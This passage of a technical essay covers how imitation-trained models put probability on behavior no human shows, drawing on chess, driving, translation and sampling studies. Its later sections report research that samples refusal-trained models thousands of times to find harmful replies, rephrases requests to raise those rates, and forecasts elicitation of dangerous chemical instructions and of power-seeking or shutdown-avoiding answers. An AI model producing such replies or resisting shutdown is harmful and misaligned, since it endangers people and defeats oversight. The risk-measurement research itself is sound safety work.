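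Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four larger language models, two T5 and two GPT-2 models, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again led to fewer false statements. The exact relationship varied with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they treat the theorem as a qualitative guide. In their design, lowering the singleton rate also makes other facts appear more often, which makes those facts easier to learn.

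In another experiment, Miao and Kearns changed calibration while holding the singleton rate fixed at 28%. They trained the smaller T5 model normally for two thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The model became less well calibrated, and its rate of false statements fell by about 40%. Its error rate when prompted for particular facts stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept lowering it slowly.

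This is a controlled example of the theorem's tradeoff. The model makes fewer false statements because it concentrates on facts it has seen often, so it copies the true frequencies less closely. Repetition is not a dependable remedy, though. In the GPT-2 models, repetition at the end of training increased false statements, while repetition at the beginning reduced them by 8–10%.

### Illegal moves in chess

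Chess games provide human demonstrations, and the rules determine exactly which moves are legal. Online servers reject illegal moves, so records of online games contain none, and any probability a model gives to illegal moves is off-support mass in the strict sense.

The rate of illegal moves is also a minimum estimate of the probability a model gives to moves no human would make, because a legality test counts a legal move as correct even when it is too pointless for anyone to play. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) found that models trained on real games were much worse at listing all the legal moves than at choosing one, as one would expect if they had learned what people play and not just what the rules allow.

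Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on chess games between humans on the website Lichess. They examined 8,313 positions, from games not used in training, in which the player to move was in check, meaning that their king was under attack and they had to respond to the attack. A model with 64 million parameters gave 2% of its probability to moves that were illegal only because of the check. This figure excludes other kinds of illegal move.

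A second model of the same size was trained with replies to check excluded from the loss, although those moves still appeared in its input as part of each game. This model gave 48% of its probability to illegal moves that ignored the check, which would have been ordinary moves if the king had been safe. Among the legal replies, the one it rated most probable matched the human's move in 64% of positions, close to the fully trained model's 68% and far above the 30% expected by chance. So the model had learned a good deal about which legal reply a person would choose, even though it gave almost half of its probability to illegal moves.

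Marosi and Antal also kept only a fraction f of the replies to check and compared models that were equally good at predicting the rest of the moves. Take the odds to be the probability of legal replies divided by the probability of moves that leave the king under attack. Their formula for a position is

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Suppose the odds of a legal move against an illegal one are 49 to 1 for a fully trained model and 1 to 1 for a model trained on no replies. For a model trained on a tenth of the replies, the odds are 0.1 × 49 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.8 to 1, so it puts about 15% of this probability on illegal moves, compared with 2% for the fully trained model. A version of the formula with one shared adjustment for all positions predicted the results of 15 models with a typical error of only 0.04 in the log odds. It needed additional fitting for most of the other skills the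 researchers tested.

The off-support mass in a situation therefore depends heavily on how often the training data include demonstrations for that situation, even among models with the same average loss elsewhere. It also falls quickly once the model trains on such demonstrations. After Marosi and Antal put the replies to check back into the loss, training on the first million tokens moved nearly a third of the model's probability away from moves that ignored the check. Those million tokens were 0.9% of the training that a new model of the same size needed to reach a comparable level.

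However, the improvement can be limited to the kind of reply demonstrated. A smaller model that had trained only on games without checks was given 3,072 replies to checks by knights, which a player can't block. Its probability of illegal output at new knight checks fell from 43% to 10%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability rose slightly, from 61% to 65%. The same number of ordinary moves caused a similar rise in those positions.

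In earlier chess experiments, models trained on more data also made fewer illegal moves. *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020) trained GPT-2 on human tournament games and checked its moves with a program that found no errors in the human games. The model made illegal moves, and made more when trained on fewer games. It still moved each type of piece in nearly the same proportions as humans did, so comparing only those proportions would have missed the illegal moves. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, a model's accuracy at choosing a piece that can legally move rose from 91.3% with a small training set to 100% with a large one.

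Fewer studies vary model size while holding the data fixed. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on the same games for the same number of passes. The smaller network made illegal moves 0.4% of the time and the larger 0.2%. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in 40 would be 15% for the smaller network and 8% for the larger.

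Marosi and Antal's models trained on games without checks also improved with size. Each test used two moves and a pair of positions, with only the first move legal in one position and only the second legal in the other. A model with 9.7 million parameters preferred the legal move in both positions for 65% of pairs, and a model with 163 million did so for 78%, although it had trained on a quarter less data. Fully trained models preferred it in both for 93–97%.

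Neither comparison isolates capacity error, because larger networks often learn more from the same examples. A larger network can therefore make fewer illegal moves even if the smaller one could also have represented the rules. To separate capacity error from error caused by limited data, researchers would have to keep adding data until the smaller network stopped improving.

### Collisions and off-road driving

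Driving is closer to the behavior people want to imitate, but the test is less exact. Researchers let a learned driver control simulated vehicles and count how often they hit something or leave the road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) assumes that both rates are near zero for human drivers, but they are not exactly zero. A model that crashes too often is therefore overspread, even if none of its crashes are outside the human support.

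*AutoWorld* (2026) describes a traffic simulator trained only to imitate, with no reward for safe driving. On nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded human driving, the simulator's collision rate was 8.14%, compared with 23.91% for the next-best method. Its score for time spent off the road was also lower, at 5.93 compared with 14.02. If the assumption about human drivers is right, even the better system crashes far more often than people do. The gap between the methods shows that much of the excess depends on how the imitator is designed and trained.

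These rates do not measure the probability that a model gives to undemonstrated behavior in a single decision. A simulated drive consists of many decisions, and small deviations can add up until a vehicle is somewhere no recorded driver has been. The collision rate combines those accumulated errors with any tendency to steer between two sensible routes. The simulators also use training losses other than the log loss.

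The recordings of human driving contain errors. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a case from the Waymo Sim Agents benchmark in which measurement noise makes a human driver appear to hit the edge of the road. The benchmark rewards similarity to the recorded driving, so simulated drivers lost points for staying on the road in that case.

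## What is found in the tail of models trained on human text

The true probabilities of human text are unknown, so researchers cannot calculate the total probability that a language model gives to text no person would write. They can only draw samples from the model and compare them with human writing. These samples have to come from the model's full distribution, but most text-generation programs discard unlikely words before each draw.

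### Translations that differ too much

Machine translation offered an early test, because several people can translate the same sentence. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) examined networks that translate English into French and German. When the French network searched for a highly probable translation, professional translators preferred its output to a human translation 46% of the time and preferred the human translation 42% of the time.

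Drawing 10,000 random translations of each sentence covered, on average, only 25% of the French network's probability. A sentence has many correct translations, so this is not an error in itself. Ott and colleagues therefore compared the variety in the network's samples with the variety in human translations. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share. Two people's French translations of the same sentence had an average BLEU of 44.5, compared with 28.6 for two samples from the network. For German, the figures were 32.1 and 24.2.

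They also collected ten new human translations for each of 500 sentences and compared every sample with the translation most similar to it. Over 200 samples per sentence, the average score was 39.1, but the most probable of the 200 scored 64.1. Many samples therefore did not closely resemble any of the ten translations.

These comparisons may exaggerate the fault. The networks learned partly from translations collected from the web, and in 1.1–2.0% of the training pairs the "translation" was mostly a copy of the source. A perfect imitator of this data would also produce more varied translations than ten hired translators would.

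Ott and colleagues avoided this problem with a control experiment. They took clean training data and replaced some of the German translations with exact copies of the English sentence. When they added few copies, the trained network produced exact copies less often than they occurred in the data. It also produced partial copies, which the training data did not contain. Exact and partial copies together matched the rate of copying in the data, so some of the probability missing from exact copies had gone to partial ones.

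Ott and colleagues suspected that their networks spread probability too widely because they could represent only smooth functions, but they did not test this. Lack of data could also be the cause. One English sentence appeared almost 800 times in the training data, with 36 different French translations, and the network's probabilities for those translations matched the human frequencies rather well. The later experiment by LeBrun and colleagues also points to estimation error, because their student models spread probability too widely even when they could have represented the demonstrator exactly.

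### Samples that drift

A well-trained model's entropy equals its log loss when both are averaged over contexts that people wrote. The two can differ when the model generates text, because it is then continuing its own words. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy of each new word rises as a generated text gets longer, both in GPT-2 and in an older type of network.

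Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 19 base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, the newest from 2024. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Their log loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end, but their entropy on text they generated rose well above that level.

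Larger models were only slightly better at prose. In the newer model families, the excess entropy on articles and stories shrank roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.13, so a model 100 times larger would have 45% less of it. In the older families it hardly shrank. On code, the exponent in the newer families was about −0.35, so a model 100 times larger would have 80% less excess entropy.

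Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model in which a generator derails once it produces a token that it saw only once in training. The chance of this at each step is the singleton rate from the Good–Turing estimate. If the n-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/n^α, the singleton rate falls with the number of training examples m as

m^(1/α − 1)

In the stories, α is about 1.1, so a thousand times as much data should only halve the rate. The same increase should cut the rate to a tenth in the code, where α is 1.5. The observed exponents are fairly close to these predictions, but Cao and colleagues caution that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

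Excess entropy doesn't show what the extra spread consists of, so for that we have to read the samples.

### What the samples contain

Cao and colleagues took excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B's continuations of Wikipedia articles, sorted them by entropy, and printed three random excerpts from each of the bottom, middle and top of the range. They describe the low-entropy excerpts as repetitive or copied from the training data, the middle ones as high-quality, and the high-entropy ones as incoherent.

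One excerpt from the top consists of word fragments, symbols and scraps of web code. Its entropy is 7.6 nats per token, equivalent to an even choice among about 2,000 tokens at every step. Another lists drinks, including "Kiwi tossed with autoimmune syrups and served on the rocks", and then moves on to recipes, a lemon garden and Nashville. The kiwi phrase is grammatical, and every word in it is common in some kind of writing. But "autoimmune" belongs to medical writing, so the phrase mixes contexts that people keep apart.

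The middle excerpts also contain errors, but these are harder to see. In one, a television show debuts on August 13, 2014, and an event happens "the following evening on August 19". No word in the sentence is odd and each date is plausible on its own, but the dates contradict each other.

People seldom write repetitive loops, but unlike stray words, these loops do not come from the low-probability tail of the next-token distribution. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that models fall into loops when a program searches for the most probable text, so the words in a loop are usually the most likely ones available.

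Only some of this material is text that no human would produce. People mix up dates, so the sentence about the television show is probably overspread, a human error that the model may make too often. The scraps of code may well be within the support of internet text as a whole, since damaged web pages are common, but they are almost certainly outside the support of text that continues an encyclopedia article. The drinks list is the best candidate for text that no one would write in any setting, except perhaps as a joke.

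None of these studies measures how often each kind of error occurs in unmodified samples. Aboulalaâ puts the total probability of implausible tokens at a few percent per step, but only as an illustration.

### Is the tail made of noise?

Hewitt and colleagues describe a language model as the true distribution mixed with nearly uniform noise. They illustrate the consequences with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting how often each continuation occurred in the training text. Most five-word sequences never occur there, so the model needs some added noise to avoid infinite log loss on new text.

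Without the noise, the 5-gram model wrote locally coherent text about a controller for a small drone. With the noise, a sentence about a medical disorder turned into a string of unrelated words, among them "Volvo" and "prostate". Once the model draws a word from the noise, the last four words form a sequence it has never seen. It has no counts for that sequence, so the next word also comes from the noise, and so do the ones after it. If the noise has a weight of 1%, the text lasts about 100 words on average before it becomes permanently incoherent.

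A neural network is less fragile because it treats similar contexts alike and can often produce sensible text after an odd word. The rising entropy in Cao and colleagues' samples shows that it does not always recover.

We can check the mixture's predictions. If the tail were nearly uniform noise, stray words would be random and each would have a tiny probability. Some evidence fits this. LeBrun and colleagues found that strings of random tokens tended to get too much probability, and the excerpt with scraps of web code looks much like noise.

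Other evidence does not fit the mixture in Hewitt and colleagues' example. The noise in that mixture gives no single token a probability much above 4 in a million, but GPT-2 XL ranks some implausible continuations of "Taylor" above many plausible ones. Hewitt and colleagues also tested a rule that discards every token below a fixed probability, with cutoffs from 0.0001 to 0.001. If the mixture were accurate, a cutoff of about 4 in a million, which is 25 to 250 times lower, would remove all the noise. They did not try one that low, so the higher cutoffs may mostly remove real but rare words.

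The partial copies in the translation experiment could be blends, which start as a copy and finish as a translation, or complete copies with a few stray words. Ott and colleagues counted an output as a partial copy if at least half of its words matched the source sentence, so their count includes both.

Nearly uniform noise therefore explains the gibberish but not the kiwi or the television show. Those errors occur only when a model gives substantial probability to particular wrong words because they resemble right ones. The softmax bottleneck and missing facts can each cause this.

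### Cutting off the tail

Truncation sampling sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before each draw and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* introduced top-p sampling to remove the "unreliable tail". This method keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, often 0.9 or 0.95.

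The improvement from top-p sampling can be large. Hewitt and colleagues report scores on MAUVE, an automatic comparison of generated and human text with a maximum score of 1. Top-p raised the smallest GPT-2 model's score from 0.59 to 0.87 and the largest model's from 0.88 to 0.94.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* bounds single-token errors. The bound implies that a cutoff of 1 − exp(−δ) removes every token outside the support if the model never underestimates a log probability by more than δ. Real models cannot come close to meeting this condition. A cutoff of 0.0009 would guarantee that removal only if the model never underestimated any token's probability by more than 0.09%. If the model gave one token half its true probability, the guarantee would require a cutoff of 0.5. The bound therefore explains why removing the least probable tokens is sensible, but not why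 the low cutoffs people use work as well as they do.

Hewitt and colleagues derive two rules from their mixture. Under the absolute rule, a word with a high probability must be real, so a sampler should keep it. Top-p breaks this rule. GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so top-p with p = 0.95 keeps only "is" and discards "was". Under the relative rule, when many words could come next, a sampler should discard only those that are improbable compared with the others. A fixed cutoff breaks this rule because it would discard thousands of good words after "The".

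Their method, eta-sampling, combines the two rules. With a typical setting, the cutoff is the smaller of

0.0009 and 0.03 × e⁻ʰ

where h is the entropy of the next-token distribution. The first number applies when entropy is low, as after "My name". At an entropy of 7 nats, the second number lowers the cutoff to 0.000027. The relative rule assumes that models are better estimated where many words are possible, which Hewitt and colleagues call probably their most tenuous assumption.

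People who were asked which of two endings more plausibly came from the same document as a given opening chose eta-sampling over top-p by 53% to 40%, but they preferred human endings to both. Eta-sampling also escaped from loops more often. Given a biography whose last few words repeated many times, the largest GPT-2 model continued the repetition in 27% of cases with top-p and 12% with eta-sampling. Top-p can keep a model in a loop because it removes so many alternatives when one word has most of the probability.

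### Real words that truncation removes

Every cutoff also removes words that people use. Suppose a rule discards words that together make up 1% of people's choices at each step. The truncated model could then produce only 37% of human passages of 100 tokens, and about one in 23,000 passages of 1,000 tokens. It would have infinite log loss on the rest.

Hewitt and colleagues warn that the losses may fall on names and topics that are already rare, and that it is very hard to tell which kinds of text a rule excludes. Readers who judge one sample at a time can't see that variety is missing. In the pilot study for *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, raters preferred the more restrictive of two settings by 50% to 42%.

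Lowering the temperature, the number that divides the model's scores before the softmax, has a similar drawback. Cao and colleagues found that it reduced the excess entropy but raised the log loss on human text. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, did the same in two of the three model families they tested, and the largest models ended up with too little entropy. These assistants can write long, coherent texts, but they no longer closely imitate the people who wrote the training data.

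A cutoff also cannot remove a wrong word that is more probable than a right one without removing the right one too. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* proposes a method that uses the token vectors in the model's last layer to reject any token whose true probability could be zero. The method rejects a token if there is a distribution that gives it zero probability, has the same average token vector as the model's output, and gives every other token at most a chosen multiple of the model's probability.

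For the panel that answers "yes" or "no" but never "maybe", the one-dimensional model gives all three answers a probability of one third, so a probability cutoff must keep all of them or none. An even split between "yes" and "no" has the same average vector as the model's output, with "maybe" at zero and the other two at 1.5 times the model's probability. Removing either "yes" or "no" while keeping the average would put everything on "maybe", at three times the model's probability. If the limit on the ratio to the model's probability is at least 1.5 but less than 3, the method rejects "maybe" and keeps "yes" and "no".

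In tests on GPT-2 with restrictive settings, the method raised MAUVE scores by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The scores rose further as the method used more of the information in the last layer, which suggests that the softmax bottleneck causes some of the errors. With looser settings the results were mixed, and human raters only slightly preferred the method. It is also slow, since the full calculation takes more than a minute on a commercial solver and an approximation adds about a tenth of a second per token.

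### Errors made of likely words

No rule of this kind helps when the model lacks the relevant information. Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the corpus, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, or 0.27%. Eta-sampling's cutoff at that entropy is 0.008%, so it keeps every date. Top-k with k = 40 removes 325 dates, but which ones it removes doesn't depend on which date is correct. Whatever a rule removes, the chance of a correct answer remains 1 in 365 on average. The same is true of "August 19" in the television example, where the model can't distinguish that day from any other.

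Measurements in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) are consistent with this. La Rosa tested 13 open, instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems and harder multiple-choice questions, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Most systems use temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0.

Sampling at a higher temperature gives the tail more probability. Suppose one token is the obvious choice and 50,000 others each have one ten-millionth of its probability. Together, the others have 0.5% of the total probability at a temperature of 1, 17% at 1.3, and 0.0005% at 0.7.

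When the sampling temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The share of responses that ran to the length limit or contained no answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while wrong answers did not increase. In a sample of Llama-3.1-8B responses that reached the limit, all those generated at 1.3 were degenerate text, while all those generated at 0.7 were coherent but too long.

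La Rosa tested truncation on four of the six fragile models, and the best rule for each restored accuracy at temperature 1.3 to within six points of its level at 0.7. On six models whose accuracy had held up, no truncation rule helped at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, and the data rule out gains above about 9 points. These models got many questions wrong, so most of their mistakes did not come from the unlikely words that truncation removes.

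Post-training also affects how much damage the tail does. Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model, but Hermes-3 lost 19 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 38. The study used only 50 questions per task and did not test base models, so its rates don't apply to pure imitators.

### Newer rules and other training losses

Several newer sampling rules are meant to keep text coherent at high temperatures. Min-p keeps every token with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability, such as 5%. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose scores are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) cuts the sorted scores at a sharp drop and reports better text even at extreme temperatures.

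The evidence that these rules improve on older ones at ordinary temperatures is weak. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-examined the original case for min-p and found no advantage over other samplers when each was tried with the same number of settings. La Rosa points out that in the tests of Min-k, top-k, top-p and min-p scored within a point of one another on the mathematics problems at a temperature of 1.0, and the methods' scores diverged only above 2.

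Another approach is to change the training so that the tail never forms. Hewitt and colleagues mention replacements for the softmax that can give a token a probability of exactly zero. Such a model also needs a different loss, because ordinary log loss would be infinite if a person used a token the model had excluded.

They also mention loss truncation, which stops rare events from adding arbitrarily large losses. In the example of the clerk who fills in forms with 100 boxes, maximum likelihood rejected the better model because it lost 230 nats on every appeal. If no form could add more than 10 nats, that model would have an average excess loss of 0.010 nats, compared with 0.051 for its rival, and training would select it. However, training would no longer distinguish a model that handles an appeal correctly one time in 100,000 from one that never does.

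Cao and colleagues prove that a model can in principle lose its excess entropy without any rise in log loss. Their procedure lowers the probability of tokens that lead to unpredictable text later. It is impractical because it requires a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary. It would also do little to prevent a wrong date, because the text after a wrong date is usually as predictable as the text after the right one.

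## How often sampling at scale reaches the tail

If an event has probability r in each independent draw, the chance of at least one occurrence in N draws is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−rN)

The average number of occurrences is rN. When rN is 1, the chance of at least one is 63%, and when rN is 3, it is 95%.

Suppose that at each token a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing something no person would do. A reply of 1,000 tokens then has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing such an event. A service that generates a billion replies a day would produce about 1,000 replies that contain one.

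UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had over 700 million weekly users. Daily messages have probably increased since then, because OpenAI had passed a billion users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports that Google's models process over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 100 trillion a day. That total includes text the models read, but even if they wrote only 1% of it, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance per token would occur about 1,000 times a day. Traffic through Google's programming interfaces also rose 40% in three months, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*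 (2026).

Testing before release covers far fewer replies than this:

| Rate per reply | Chance of at least one in 10,000 tests | Average number per day in 2.5 billion replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 250,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 2,500 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 2.5 |

If 10,000 tests produce no event, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, because a rate that high would produce no events in 5% of such test runs. At 2.5 billion replies a day, ChatGPT's 2025 level, that rate would produce 750,000 events a day. To show with the same confidence that an event happens less than once a day on average, a developer would need 7.5 billion tests with no events, equal to three days of that traffic.

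A leak of one billionth is also too small to detect in the training loss, because it adds only about a billionth of a nat per token. If the loss per token has a standard deviation of about 2 nats, its average over a trillion independent tokens still has a standard error of 2 millionths of a nat, 2,000 times the size of the effect.

### A stray word and a whole plan

A softmax model that samples from its full distribution gives some probability to off-support tokens at almost every step, so at this scale it is nearly certain to reach the tail somewhere. It may still never produce a particular behavior in the tail.

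In the mixture that Hewitt and colleagues describe, random noise gives no single off-support token a probability much above 4 in a million. If each token is drawn independently from the noise, a specific string of three such tokens has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ at any given position. At 100 trillion sampled tokens a day, that string would appear about once every five months, and a specific string of four about once every 100,000 years.

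The probability is far smaller for a long plan. Suppose a plan has fifty steps and the model takes each one with probability 1%, regardless of the earlier steps. The probability of the whole plan is 0.01⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A billion draws a day since the Big Bang would total about 5 × 10²¹ draws.

Now suppose that the first step has a probability of 1%, but that after taking it the model takes each later step with probability 99%. The probability of the whole plan is

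0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.6%

which is close to the rate of the first step alone. If the later steps have a probability of only 90% each, the plan still occurs about once in 17,000 draws, or nearly 60,000 times a day in a billion replies.

The rate therefore depends much more on how many separate unlikely choices a plan requires than on its length. Suppose that each unlikely choice has a probability of 1% and that everything else is nearly certain to follow. At a billion replies a day, a plan with four such choices occurs about ten times a day, a plan with six about once every three years, and a plan with ten about once every 270 million years. Truncation sampling would not reliably prevent any of them, since many of the cutoffs in use allow a token with a probability of 1%.

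The frequency of individual steps does not show how they are correlated. If 1% of the sentences in a collection of fifty-sentence letters are insults, all the writers may be inserting insults at random, or one writer in a hundred may be writing nothing else. A letter made up entirely of insults has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in the first case and 1% in the second.

Maximum likelihood teaches a model such patterns when they occur in human behavior. In the second case, a model that gives every sentence an independent 1% chance of being an insult has an average loss 2.7 nats per letter higher than a model that recognizes the kind of writer from the first sentence. A good imitator therefore learns that some kinds of behavior persist once they begin.

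Once a model takes a step outside the support, one that no person would take, the resulting context has no weight in the training objective. The model's next step then depends on how it generalizes from other contexts.

After one odd step, a model may recover, leaving one odd word in an otherwise normal reply. It may also become incoherent, which is not a competent plan either. The 5-gram model with added noise does this, and some of the high-entropy samples that Cao and colleagues collected suggest that larger models can too. But a model may also treat the odd step as evidence of what kind of text it is writing and continue in the same way. Each later step could then be ordinary given the one before it, even if no person would carry out the whole sequence. A model with very little off-support probability per token could therefore produce long, coherent and inhuman behavior nearly as often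 as it takes a first odd step.

### Repeated draws from models trained to refuse

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rare but coherent behavior appears when a model answers the same prompt many times. The study used 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, such as a request for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The requests included no special wording to get around the models' safety training.

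The researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request from five models at a temperature of 1. An automatic judge scored each reply for harmfulness. For comparison, they produced one "greedy" reply per request by choosing the most probable token at every step.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
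| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the number of requests with a harmful reply rose from 1 to 56. Some of the increase could come from the switch from greedy replies to random ones. But Angell and colleagues found that the share of requests with a harmful reply kept rising for every model as they drew more samples. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample sizes, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

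The remaining requests may still have a nonzero rate of harmful replies. A request with a rate of one in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of producing at least one harmful reply in 10,000 draws.

The researchers acknowledge that errors by the judge could inflate the figures. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, these errors alone would give 63% of requests at least one "harmful" reply. An error rate that high is unlikely for Olmo-3-7B's replies, because a uniform rate of 2 in 100,000 would be enough to produce the model's entire 17.9%. The judge could still make more mistakes on other models' replies.

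If most of the flagged replies are real, they are strong evidence that the word choices within a reply are correlated. A useful explanation of how to do something harmful is usually dozens of words long. If each word were independently unlikely, 10,000 samples would almost never produce such an explanation. A few early words must therefore make the rest much more likely.

However, these results don't measure the probability that models give to behavior no human demonstrated. People do write deceptive emails and harmful instructions, and such replies are rare from these five models because developers fine-tuned them all to refuse. The experiment therefore shows that sampling can reach coherent, low-probability behavior when the training text contains examples of how that behavior continues, but not that a model would be equally coherent after a step nobody has ever taken.

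### Estimating a rate without waiting for the event

Drawing 10,000 replies per request is expensive, and it still says little about rates far below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. The idea is to sample from a modified distribution in which the event is more common, and then correct for the modification. Each sample counts in proportion to

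(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the modified one)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply one time in 10,000 and the modified model gives one time in ten. Five hundred draws from the original would contain 0.05 harmful replies on average, while 500 draws from the modified model would contain 50. Each harmful reply from the modified model would count, on average, as a thousandth of a reply, so the estimate would be one in 10,000.

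The estimates largely agreed with the results of 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method is correct on average as long as the modified model can produce every reply the original can. But an estimate can still be much too low if the modified model rarely produces some important kind of harmful reply, because a limited sample will probably miss it.

Because this method takes less computation, the researchers could test how much the wording of a request affects the probability of a harmful reply. They had another language model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand for the rephrasing with the highest estimate. The first figure is too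 small to check by ordinary sampling, and selecting the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the contrast somewhat.

Such differences make the rate for a single prompt a poor guide to the rate in use. If people used those 26 wordings equally often, the worst one alone would make the average rate about 6 in 100,000, about ten million times the estimate for the original.

### From a small set of prompts to a large one

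When every prompt has its own rate pᵢ, the chance of at least one event becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few unusual prompts can dominate this figure, and a small test set will probably not contain them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how often these prompts will produce the behavior, based on the prompts that developers have tested.

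They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behavior its elicitation probability, p. After estimating p for each test prompt, they convert it to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which increases with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. For this shape, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ is approximately a straight-line function of ψ when ψ is large. They fit the line to the ten highest-scoring test prompts and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

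Define Q(n) so that one prompt in n has an elicitation probability above Q(n). The straight line implies that −ln Q(n) is a power law in n, so −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. Then −ln Q(n) has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 2/3. Applying the same factor again for each further tenfold increase in n gives a forecast that one prompt in 10,000 exceeds 0.2% and one in 100,000 exceeds 1.7%.

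The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. To save computation, in most tests they measured the probability of one specific sentence containing harmful information. This leaves out other sentences with the same content, so it understates the chance of getting the information.

One comparison used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of these misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sizes, forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasting too low is the more serious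 error for safety, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across a set of prompts. This chance can be high even when no single prompt has a high elicitation probability, as in the arithmetic at the start of this section. With 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

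A smaller test used actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the probability of one fixed sentence. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt and checked each for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. The highest elicitation probabilities often followed the expected pattern, though not for every substance. In three quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would exceed an elicitation probability of 50%.

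The researchers also ran tests more relevant to undemonstrated plans. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the tests covered single choices between two written options rather than long plans, and a model may behave differently without being given options.

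The forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if users search for wordings that produce the behavior or start using a model for new tasks. The results also depend on only ten test prompts, which may not be far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test set. Real deployments require a much larger extrapolation, since going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million. In the example above, the forecast for the most extreme prompt in a billion would be 45%. The fitted curve keeps rising toward 100%, so the method assumes that some sufficiently rare prompt will almost always produce the behavior. This is plausible for harmful instructions, which a model has often seen people write, but nobody has tested it for behavior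 outside the support.

### Estimates for models that only imitate

The tests with 19 substances included two base models and the Claude assistants built from them, but the outputs of interest were harmful instructions, which people also write. A few other studies of rare outputs use models trained only to imitate.

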